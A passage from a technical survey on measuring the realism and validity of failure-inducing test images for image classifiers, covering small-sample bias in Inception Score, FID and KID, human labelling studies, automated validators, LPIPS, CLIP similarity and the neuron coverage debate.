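The logarithm of the Inception Score is the entropy of the average class probabilities minus the average entropy of each image's class probabilities. The second term is a plain average over images, so it has no bias. The first term is biased downwards because the average probabilities in a small sample fluctuate around their true values. Entropy is a concave function, meaning its graph curves downwards, so these fluctuations lower it on average.

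If a generator produces images of cats and dogs equally often, and the network assigns probability 1 to the correct animal in each image, the true Inception Score is 2. With a sample of two images, the score is 1 half the time, when both show the same animal, and 2 otherwise, so it averages 1.5. With four images, it averages about 1.75.

Chong and Forsyth derive the general result and show that this bias also depends on the generator. Their argument covers the logarithm of the Inception Score, and taking the exponential to get the score pushes the average up slightly. In their experiments, however, the score itself still rose with the number of images.

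A small test suite lowers the Inception Score only slightly when there are few classes. If the network is certain about every image and ten classes are equally likely, 100 random images score about 9.6 on average, where the true value is 10. A tester can avoid this error by picking exactly ten seeds per class, if the tool preserves the classes. The error is much larger with many classes. A set of $N$ images can't score above $N$, so a perfect 100-image sample from all 1,000 ImageNet classes scores at most 100, a tenth of the true value.

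### A tool that finds more failures gets a better score

Testers often score only the images that made the classifier fail, and two tools rarely find the same number of them. The tool that finds more has a larger test suite, which reduces the bias in both its Inception Score and its Fréchet Inception Distance.

In the invented example at the start, one tool reported 200 failures and the other 120. Suppose all of these images were perfect samples from the same distribution. In the idealised case, the first tool would have an expected FID of about 2,850 $s^2$ and the second about 3,130 $s^2$. With ten equally likely classes, their Inception Scores would be about 9.8 and 9.6. The first tool would look better on both measures only because it reported more failures.

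Suite size also affects comparisons between settings of one tool. If a tester makes stronger changes to the images, the tool finds more failures, and the larger suite can offset some of the rise in FID that those changes cause. FID might then stay flat while the images get worse.

### Many variants of a few seeds

Making more images from the same seeds doesn't fully solve the problem, because variants of one seed resemble each other and the formulas for sampling error assume independent images. A tester who makes 50 variants of each of 100 seeds can't treat the resulting 5,000 images as independent samples, even though that total seems close to the usual practice for image generators.

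Suppose that 90% of a feature's variance comes from differences between seeds and 10% from differences between variants of the same seed. With total variance $s^2$, the variance of the suite's average is

$$\frac{0.9\,s^2}{100} + \frac{0.1\,s^2}{5000} = 0.00902\,s^2.$$

About 111 independent images would give the same value, so for the mean term the other 4,889 images add almost nothing. For the covariance term, the variants add directions beyond the first 99, but those directions have little variance if the changes to the seeds are small.

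Medical researchers face the same problem when several images come from one patient. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, handles it by drawing patients first and then image slices from each patient. The variation between repeated draws then reflects how the score would change with a new group of patients. A tester can do the same by drawing seeds first and then variants of each seed.

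### Comparing a suite with its own seeds

Using the seeds as the reference set nearly eliminates the bias but also changes what FID measures, because both sets then share the same accidents of sampling. For example, if the 100 seeds happen to include unusually many dark photographs, so does the test suite.

Suppose a tool moves every image's features by the same small amount $\delta$. The suite then has the same covariance as the seeds, and its FID is $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$, however few images it contains. In the idealised case, a fresh set of 100 untouched real images would score nearly 3,400 $s^2$ against the same seeds. Slightly damaged copies of the seeds therefore score as far more natural than new real photographs.

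Gulrajani and colleagues treated memorised CIFAR-10 training images as the output of a generator. FID was 0.51 against the training set and 5.63 against the test set, although the images were real in both cases. A GAN scored 38.6 against either set, because its images were not copies of the training data.

A low FID against the seeds therefore means that the tool changed the features little overall. That can be useful to know, and it can be measured well with small samples. This FID doesn't show how close the images are to real images in general, and it can't be compared with an FID computed against the training data.

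If only 40 of the 100 seeds produced a failure, comparing the 40 resulting images with all 100 seeds brings back much of the sampling error. Comparing them with only the 40 seeds they came from avoids this, but then each tool has a different reference set.

### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate FID without bias for all distributions. They take a mixture of two distributions in which the first has weight $\alpha$. The expected value of any estimate from $n$ samples is then a polynomial in $\alpha$, but the true FID can contain the square root of a quadratic in $\alpha$, which is not a polynomial.

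They propose a different measure, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses the same 2,048 Inception features but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with features $x$ and $y$ is

$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{2048} + 1\right)^3,$$

where $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching features. To compute KID:

1. Average the similarity over all pairs of different images within the test suite.
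2. Do the same within the reference set.
3. Average the similarity over all pairs with one image from each set.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

KID estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which CMMD computes on CLIP features. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, so KID is zero on average for any number of independent images, though single estimates can be negative. In the comparison of real CIFAR-10 photographs, KID was practically zero with 2,000 images, when FID was still large. Because its kernel is cubic, KID also responds to skewness in the features, which FID does not measure.

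Unbiased estimates are noisier. *M3-Score* compared FID with a score based on this kind of estimate. With 100 images, the standard deviation between repeated draws was 3.6% of the average for FID and 6.7% for the unbiased score. With 25 images, it was 9.0% and 13.0%. But over a twentyfold range of sample sizes, the unbiased score's highest average was only 1.05 times its lowest. The paper recommends FID for internal comparisons at one fixed small size and the unbiased score for comparisons between studies. Its recommendation of FID is doubtful for test generators, since using the same number of images doesn't make the bias equal across generators.

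Bińkowski and colleagues computed KID from repeated subsets of 1,000 images. On bedroom photographs, two of their better GANs scored 0.028 and 0.032, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001. With only 100 images, those deviations would be at least three times as large, so noise could easily hide the 0.004 difference between the two GANs.

KID is unbiased only if the images are independent. Variants of one seed are too similar to each other, which raises the average similarity within the suite and makes KID too high. If the reference set contains the suite's own seeds, the average similarity between the suite and the reference set is too high, and KID is too low. KID also uses no labels, and it misses any differences that the Inception features don't capture.

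### Extrapolation to an unlimited number of images

FID is nearly linear in $1/N$, so Chong and Forsyth fit a line and take its value at $1/N = 0$, which they call FID-infinity. They generate 50,000 images and fit the line to the FIDs of 15 subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000 images. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were accurate. The same procedure works for the Inception Score, whose line slopes the other way.

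The simplest version, as described in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, needs only two subsets. The tester computes FID on two-thirds of the images, doubles it, and subtracts the FID of the remaining third. Any error proportional to $1/N$ cancels. In the idealised case with perfect images, where the right answer is zero, this gives:

| Images available | Ordinary FID | Extrapolated from two subsets |
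|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21 $s^2$ | −0.5 $s^2$ |
| 10,000 | 108 $s^2$ | −17 $s^2$ |
| 99 | 3,220 $s^2$ | 3,150 $s^2$ |

The method fails on the smallest set because the bias is proportional to $1/N$ only when there are many more images than features. Chong and Forsyth used at least 5,000 images for every point on their line. They also reduced noise by choosing evenly spaced latent vectors, but a tester can't do this when a search for failures chooses the vectors.

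The 2026 paper proves that the worst-case bias grows with $d^2/n$ for ordinary FID and with $d^3/n^2$ for the extrapolated version, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. It proposes two improvements. One combines more subsets to cancel further terms of the bias, and the other estimates the terms separately, from different batches of images.

In experiments with seven ImageNet generators, the first method did about as well with 10,000 images as the older extrapolation did with 50,000. The true values were unknown, so the researchers compared the results with estimates from 300,000 images. Even at that size, ordinary FID was still noticeably higher than the corrected estimates in some settings. These methods are useful for image generators, but the ImageNet tests used at least 10,000 images. The second method also needs a first batch proportional in size to the number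 of features, and a suite of 100 images is too small for that.

### Fewer features and equal subsamples

Using fewer features reduces the bias. In the idealised case, 100 perfect images score about 12 $s^2$ with 64 features, which is a fifth of the total variance of 64 $s^2$. With 2,048 features, the bias was more than one and a half times the total variance.

A tester could use fewer features by taking them from an earlier layer of the network or by choosing another network. *HistoFID* (2026), a paper on images of tissue samples, compares networks with as few as 512 features. But 512 is still far too many for 100 images, and any feature the tester drops might have revealed a fault.

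Cutting all suites to the same size is easier. If one tool has 200 failures and another 120, the tester can draw 120 at random from the first, repeat this many times and average the scores. *HistoFID* similarly uses the same number of images in each baseline comparison as in the comparison it helps to judge. Equal sizes remove the advantage of having more failures. They don't help when the tools differ in variety, as the half-spread example showed, and they make the larger suite's bias as bad as the smaller one's.

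### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might vary. The tester draws 100 images from the 100 in the suite, putting each back after drawing it, and computes the score. The tester repeats this many times and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of the results.

A bootstrap interval describes noise but not bias. In the artificial example by Bińkowski and colleagues, the intervals around the two estimates would have been narrow and favoured the wrong model. Bootstrapping a small suite also tends to raise FID. When 100 images are drawn with replacement from a suite of 100, only about 63 different ones appear on average, so the draw covers even fewer directions than the original suite and tends to have a higher FID. The interval can therefore lie mostly above the original suite's FID.

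If each seed has several variants, the tester should draw whole seeds with all their variants. Drawing images individually would treat the variants as independent and make the interval too narrow.

### Real images as a baseline

The easiest check is to score real images in the same way as the test suite. For a 100-image suite, a tester draws 100 unmodified real images with the same mix of classes, excludes them from the reference set, and computes the same score. Repeating this with other draws gives the range of scores that real images get at that sample size.

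Bińkowski and colleagues include a row for real images in their tables. On bedroom photographs, the real images had an Inception Score of 2.36, lower than that of every GAN in the comparison, including one with an FID of 293. The researchers concluded that the Inception Score was meaningless on that dataset. On MNIST, where they replaced Inception with a network trained on digits, real test images had a Fréchet distance of 4.3 and one GAN's digits had 3.4. The GAN's digits are unlikely to have been more realistic than the real ones. The researchers scored 100,000 generated digits, more than MNIST contains, so a difference in sample size may explain part of the gap.

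A suite that scores far above the range for real images probably differs from them, unless it comes from so few seeds that it behaves like a much smaller sample. To check for this, the tester can also score the unaltered seeds against the same reference. The seeds and the suite share most of their sampling error, so if the suite scores much higher than the seeds, the tool's changes are the likely cause.

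A score within the range is weak evidence that the images are realistic, because with 100 images the range may be wide enough to include seriously damaged suites. The tester also can't remove the bias by subtracting the real images' score. In the idealised case with 100 images, this would give the suite with half the proper spread a distance of about −1,100 $s^2$, so it would score as more realistic than real images.

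## Checking the scores against people, automated validators and learned similarity

A tester can compute a pixel distance, an Inception Score or an FID without knowing what the test images show. Only people can settle whether an image is valid and whether it has kept its label. In three related studies, all co-written by Vincenzo Riccio, hundreds of people answered questions about failure-inducing inputs, and we can judge the automatic checks against their answers.

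### Asking people what an image shows

Riccio and Tonella compared five test input generators: DeepXplore, DeepJanus, Feature Perturbations (the tool by Dunn and colleagues), DLFuzz and Sinvad. DLFuzz adds faint pixel noise chosen to cause a failure and raise neuron coverage. Sinvad adds random numbers to single entries of a latent vector.

Each tool made 100 failure-inducing inputs for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. Each also made 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which had no suitable model for photographs. The expected label was always 5 for the digits and pizza for ImageNet.

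The researchers then collected human labels as follows:

1. They spread the 1,080 images over 110 surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.
2. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks.
3. They asked what each image showed. For digits, workers chose one of the ten classes or "not a handwritten digit" (or house number). For ImageNet, they chose pizza, the class that the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object.
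4. They put one image with an obvious answer into each survey and rejected the answers of anyone who got it wrong.
5. Two people answered each survey, which makes 220 assessors in all.
6. If one assessor found an image valid and the other found it invalid, the researchers discarded it.

Workers named what they saw, so a single answer was enough to judge both validity and label preservation. If a worker calls a distorted 5 a 6, the worker considers the image valid, but it has not kept its original label.

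| Task | Tool | Assessors agreed on validity | Valid, among those | Label kept, among the valid | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
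| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
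| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts and percentages, gives the number of images that the classifier got wrong and people still recognized as the expected class.

All 100 of Sinvad's house-number images counted as failures, but people confirmed only 6. Both assessors found 67 of the images valid, but 61 of those had become a different digit. Changing the digit doesn't make an image less natural, so a measure of naturalness shouldn't score those 61 lower.

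DLFuzz had the highest validity on every task, sometimes tied with other tools. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the slight changes it makes to images. DeepXplore's brightness change, by contrast, turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest that pixel tools should stop altering an image once its distance from the seed, such as L2, passes a limit. The pixel tools they tested either had no limit or limited only each individual change, so small changes could add up.

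It is odd, then, that DLFuzz kept only half the labels on SVHN. Some of those house numbers may have been hard to read even before DLFuzz altered them, since the crops are blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits. The surveys contained only generated images and the attention check, so unlike the studies of pixel distances, they provide no baseline error rate for unaltered seeds.

Discarding disagreements also affects the percentages. For SVHN, it removed between 24 and 32 images per tool. For Sinvad on ImageNet, it left 6 valid and 4 invalid images out of 20, so validity could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the 10 disputed images are counted. Disputed images could arguably be counted as invalid, since a valid image is one that a person can label with confidence. Weissl and colleagues instead let people answer "Unsure" and report the share of those answers as an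 ambiguity score.

### Three generative models with the same search

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations differ in both how they search and where they make changes, so it is hard to tell what causes the lost labels. In their benchmark of generative models, Maryam and colleagues used the same latent-space search with variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and diffusion models. They drew 100 seeds for each model and task and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. The tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

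They recruited 364 assessors, again assigned two to each image, and used the same quality checks. For ImageNet, assessors could now choose among the expected class, the eight most common wrong predictions, another real-world object and no real-world object.

The researchers ran each search with a small starting step and with one ten times larger. In the results below for the larger step, each cell gives the number of failures, then how many of those both assessors found valid, then how many of the valid ones also kept their label.

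| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Together these searches reported 1,104 failures, and people confirmed 363 of them, or 33%. On SVHN, the diffusion model reported the most failures and had the fewest confirmed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had the most confirmed failures. (The paper's text credits it with up to 32 times as many as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts in its table are 37 and 5.)

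Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger step harms validity or label preservation across all models, but it did in at least one case. For the diffusion model on SVHN, the larger step raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number of confirmed failures from 15 to 4, so a tester who looked only at total failures would have chosen the worse setting.

The validity percentages in this study are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues divided by all failures, including images on which assessors disagreed. The seeds for the GANs and diffusion models were also synthetic, and assessors saw only the final images, so some labels counted as lost may have been wrong from the start.

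### Validators that try to redraw the image

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that automatically judge whether an image is valid. Both rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE encodes each image as a latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. Because it was trained only on real images of the task, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Both programs treat a bad enough reconstruction as a sign that the image is invalid.

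DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation, works as follows:

1. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, and DAIV turns the errors and the spreads into a fidelity score that is high for a good reconstruction.
2. The tester runs DAIV on real images of the task and on an anomaly set, which contains images of something else. For MNIST the anomaly set was FashionMNIST, which shows clothing. For SVHN it was CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet it was CelebA, which shows faces.
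3. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two sets.
4. It rejects any test image whose fidelity falls below that threshold.

SelfOracle, which its designers built for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly set:

1. It measures the reconstruction error of each training image.
2. It fits a smooth curve, a Gamma distribution, to those errors.
3. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary images that SelfOracle may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, or one in 10,000.
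4. SelfOracle sets the threshold so that this share of the curve lies above it, and rejects any test image with a larger error.

Reconstruction error has some of the weaknesses of a pixel distance. Suppose one tool adds 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and the VAE reconstructs the digit without the added grey. The squared errors sum to 7.84. If another tool adds a five-pixel white stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, and the VAE leaves the stroke out, they sum to only 5. The validator would therefore reject the harmless grey change before the one that altered the digit.

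### Where the validators disagree with people

In this study, the validators DAIV and SelfOracle judged an average of 84% of the generated images valid. The average gives each task equal weight, so ImageNet, where both validators accepted every image, counts as much as the far larger digit suites. Weighting each image equally would lower the figure by about six points.

The second is the 78% agreement with people, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. It is the average share of images for which a validator's verdict matched that of two assessors who agreed with each other. Accepting every image would have scored 88%, averaged the same way, because people found most of the images valid.

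The counts for single tools are worse still. On SVHN, DeepJanus produced black-and-white house numbers that look nothing like the colour photographs in the dataset. SelfOracle rejected all but one of the 76 on which the assessors agreed, although the assessors could read 46 of them. Across all the other suites, the assessors found 65 images invalid. SelfOracle accepted all 65 and rejected 61 valid images. DAIV caught 10 of the 65 but rejected 170 valid images.

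Most of these errors come from MNIST. Every real MNIST digit has a black background, and a little noise behind a legible digit was enough for a rejection. But both validators accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people found unrecognisable, perhaps because an almost uniform image is easy to redraw.

ImageNet has the opposite problem, because its photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to reconstruct almost any combination of textures. The validators accepted some Sinvad images that assessors saw as an incoherent patchwork, because each piece resembled parts of the training images. A threshold for DAIV was also hard to find, because faces and ImageNet photographs share many low-level features.

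Riccio and Tonella conclude that people check whether an image is meaningful for the task, whereas these validators check whether it resembles the training data. FID also measures resemblance to a set of real images, but it uses different features and scores a whole suite at once. Like the validators, it would probably penalise the black-and-white house numbers that people could read, and fail to flag Sinvad's digits that looked natural but had changed class.

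### A validator trained on human labels

Maryam and colleagues trained a network, DEEPNAQQAL, directly on people's verdicts in 2026. They took VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, replaced its output with two classes, valid and invalid, and trained only the new layers.

For the digits, they reused the images and labels from Riccio and Tonella. The earlier study had only 80 ImageNet images, too few for training, so they generated 480 new ones, 120 from each of four tools. They also recruited 96 new assessors. Invalid images were scarce, so they added slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of images from the smaller groups, keeping a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it.

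The researchers trained DEEPNAQQAL on 70% of the images and compared it with six other validators. DeepSVDD draws a sphere around the features of real images and rejects whatever falls outside. LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are language models that accept images, and the researchers gave them a written definition of validity. The table shows how often each validator matched the human label, and how often a rule that accepts every image did.

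| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPNAQQAL | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accept everything | about 96% | about 81% | – |

On both digit tasks, only DEEPNAQQAL did better than accepting every image. Its lead on MNIST is small and is based on very few cases, since 30% of the labelled digits include only about six invalid ones.

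The advantage is much clearer when DEEPNAQQAL is trained on other images from the same tool. When trained and tested on DeepXplore's MNIST digits, it was right 98.0% of the time, compared with 81% for accepting every image. For DeepJanus's SVHN images, it was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 61% for accepting every image.

For tools not seen in training, the validator averaged 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN. This is hardly better than accepting every image, which would have averaged 95.9% and 80.9%, though Maryam and colleagues describe it as stable generalisation. On ImageNet, with Sinvad's images held out, DEEPNAQQAL, DAIV and LLaVA all scored 77.3%, the same score they would get by accepting every image.

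A tester using such a validator should therefore label a sample from the tool in question. The sample may not need to be large. With a tenth of the training data, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet, although these small drops partly reflect how many images are valid.

The language models' judgments were erratic. People found all 99 of DLFuzz's undisputed MNIST digits valid, but GPT-5.1 agreed on only 26% of them. Adding examples of valid and invalid images to the prompt made the judgments worse, because the models repeated the examples' labels. GPT-5.1 did better than the older GPT-4o on all three tasks, so later models may improve further.

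None of these validators checks whether an image still matches its original label, so even a perfect one would pass the 61 house numbers that Sinvad turned into other digits.

### LPIPS

The validators judge a test image without its seed. LPIPS, which stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the two. Despite its name it is a distance, so a low value means that the images are similar. *Prompt-Free Conditional Diffusion for Multi-object Image Augmentation* (2025) outlines the calculation:

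1. Run both images through a pretrained network and record the features of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of features to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, square the differences, multiply each by a weight and add them up.
4. Average over positions and combine the layers.

With $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ for the scaled features of seed and test image, $l$ for the layer, $i$ for one of its $P_l$ positions, $c$ for the feature and $w$ for the weights, a common form is

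$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{P_l} \sum_i \sum_c w_{lc} \left(\hat y_{lic} - \hat y'_{lic}\right)^2$$

For example, a position might have two features, each with a weight of 1. If the features are (3, 4) in the seed and (4, 3) in the test image, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the test image's features are (6, 8) instead, they scale to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the seed's, and the position contributes zero.

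The weights tie LPIPS to human judgement. *Scene Perceived Image Perceptual Score (SPIPS)* (2025) explains that a measure of this type can use the plain distance between network features or fit a second model to human ratings. For LPIPS, people looked at an original image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The designers fitted the weights to those choices.

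That is evidence about visible similarity, not validity. If a tool opens the loop of a 9 until it looks like a 4, LPIPS may stay low because most of the digit is the same. If it repaints the background of a dog photograph, LPIPS may be high although the dog is unchanged.

LPIPS can also be used as a diversity score, where a higher value is better. *Prompt-Free Conditional Diffusion for Multi-object Image Augmentation* averages it between original and generated images for this purpose. *DeepXplore* also treated higher L1 values as better.

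### Cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings

CLIP condenses an image or a text into one list of numbers, its embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96.

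*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) explains that the standard CLIP-Score compares an image with a text. A tester can instead compare a test image with its seed. The text version is more useful for images that began as random noise, because the tester can compare them with a phrase such as "a photo of a teddy bear". This helps assess whether the image matches its label, which LPIPS does not do.

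The human evidence for CLIP mostly concerns whole sets of generated images. The same paper notes that replacing Inception features with CLIP features brought FID closer to human judgement in several settings. This result doesn't establish how similar a seed and a test image must be for people to give them the same label. A suitable similarity threshold would probably differ between tasks, because captions distinguish dogs from trucks far more often than they distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9.

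### Images optimised against neural networks

LPIPS and CLIP similarity both depend on neural networks, and test generators search for images that neural networks handle badly. PGD's method for raising a classifier's loss can work on any number that a network computes smoothly from the pixels. An attacker could use it to make an invisible change that moves an image's features a long way, so that a harmless image scores badly, or a visible change that barely moves them. Deliberate optimisation has produced noise images with a near-perfect Inception Score.

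A test generator usually attacks only the classifier under test, so the damage to another network's features is a side effect and may be slight. The risk of damage is greater if the two networks are similar. One common version of LPIPS uses VGG features, and the ImageNet classifier in the studies by Riccio and Tonella and in DEEPNAQQAL was VGG16. DEEPNAQQAL's validator reused most of that network, but its judgments still matched people's on 96.1% of the ImageNet images, so the attack had not removed the information the validator needed.

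The risk is greatest when a tool's search objective includes LPIPS or CLIP similarity. The search then looks for images that score well, and some may do so only because of errors in the measure. A tester can reduce this risk by using one network in the search and an unrelated one for the final check.

### Comparing the measures with human labels

The most useful evidence would be a set of failure-inducing images with both human validity labels and the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, Inception Score and FID. No study seems to report all of these. Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues, in either paper, give any of these scores for the images that people judged.

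The nearest substitute is *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, which correlates 13 measures with human labels. It uses two collections of altered images that their makers had not selected for causing failures. One consists of 6,493 photographs of power-grid equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Two trained labellers checked these images for distortions and invented objects, and experts then checked whether the changes had preserved defects in the equipment. They found 54% of the images valid.

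The other has 1,574 CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness, contrast, frost or JPEG compression. People saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. An altered image counted as valid if most people gave it the same answer as the original, and 81% were valid. "Valid" here therefore means something closer to label preservation.

A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation with the labels, and 0 means no straight-line relation. A useful distance or error measure should correlate negatively with the labels.

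| Measure | Power-grid photographs | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (squared L2 divided by the number of values) | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity of network features | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Perceptual loss, a distance between network features | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The first two rows contain the same information. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is a logarithm of the inverse of the mean squared error, so a limit on one accepts the same images as a suitable limit on the other. The same is true of L2 when all the images are one size. The correlation of 0.47 therefore better indicates how well an L2 limit could work on the power-grid photographs than −0.23, which a few very large errors can distort. On CIFAR-10, L2 appears to be useless for this purpose.

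Feature similarity was the best measure on the large photographs but did not work on the small ones. The paper attributes the generally weaker results on CIFAR-10 to its low resolution. The very short viewing time may also have made the labels less reliable. Reconstruction error failed on both datasets, although the researchers had not adapted the VAE's design to each one.

Combining all 13 measures worked better than relying on one. The paper's tool, HiL-TV, trains a simple classifier on them and sends any image that it classifies with low confidence to a person. It reached 96% accuracy on the power-grid photographs after people had labelled 19.5% of them. On CIFAR-10, people had to label 48.8% of the images to reach the same accuracy. Both accuracy figures include the images that people labelled. On the remaining CIFAR-10 images, the tool's labels were correct about 92% of the time.

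The evidence on FID is fragmentary. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) used it to measure realism, but found that a dataset with a worse FID could look more real than one with a better FID. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) reports FID and LPIPS together with a human study of its failure-inducing inputs. People named the object correctly 98% of the time, but rated the realism of the changes at only 6.35 out of 10 on average. Validity and naturalness clearly differed here, but averages like these can't show whether FID or LPIPS agrees with the human answers.

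Checking pixel distances or LPIPS against human labels would take fairly little work, because Riccio and Tonella have published their images, and each image would have its own distance and label. Checking the Inception Score and FID is harder, because each suite yields only one value to compare with its share of valid images. Riccio and Tonella have at most five suites per task, with no more than 100 images in each, and at that size the bias in FID could easily exceed the differences between tools.

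## Naturalness scores in the dispute over neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests execute. If no test executes a statement, the tests can't reveal a fault in it. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks, and *DeepXplore* made it a goal for test generators. Harel-Canada and colleagues later argued that pursuing this goal makes test suites worse, partly because the images become less natural. Their evidence on naturalness consists of Inception Scores and FIDs. Yuan and colleagues then used the same two scores to argue for a different kind of coverage.

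### What neuron coverage counts

A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the outputs of earlier units. Harel-Canada and colleagues scale the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and call a neuron activated if its scaled output exceeds a threshold $t$. For a test suite $T$ and a network with the set of neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{\text{number of neurons that at least one image in } T \text{ activates above } t}{|N|}$$

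(Their printed formula has "for all" images, which would make coverage fall or stay level as the suite grows. That is presumably a slip.)

Suppose a test suite contains one image, for which the four neurons in a layer output 1, 2, 5 and 9. Scaled to between 0 and 1, these outputs become 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1. Two of the four exceed a threshold of 0.2, so the layer's coverage is 50%. If another image activates the second neuron, coverage rises to 75%.

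Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. For ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 classifier, unaltered images gave an average coverage of 95% at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75.

Those who argue for raising neuron coverage assume that each neuron detects its own feature, so an inactive neuron indicates behaviour the tests have missed. Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute this with a visualisation of a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. They add that high coverage could mislead even if every neuron had its own feature. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a tester could reach full coverage with a single picture containing both, without ever testing a road that has only one of them.

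*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examines earlier work that questioned whether coverage criteria are useful for testing networks at all.

### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim by adding a term that raises coverage to two attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and PGD. For CW, they added it to the sum that the attack minimises, with L-infinity as the distance. If $x$ is the seed and $\delta$ the change, the new term is

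$$ \lambda \sum_l D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta) \,\|\, U\big)$$

It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ to compare the distribution of activity in layer $l$ with $U$, the uniform distribution over the layer's neurons. If four neurons have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activity, the divergence is 0.45, and if each has 25%, it is zero. Reducing the divergence therefore tends to increase the activity of the less active neurons. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of this term relative to fooling the classifier and keeping the change small.

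The researchers ran the attacks on eight networks. Four classify MNIST digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet56 and DenseNet121), and two predict a steering angle from images taken by a car's front camera (DAVE2 and DAVE2-N). Each suite started from 100 images spread evenly over the classes. The researchers produced 2,095 suites by varying the layer that the term acted on, the attack's settings, and $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000.

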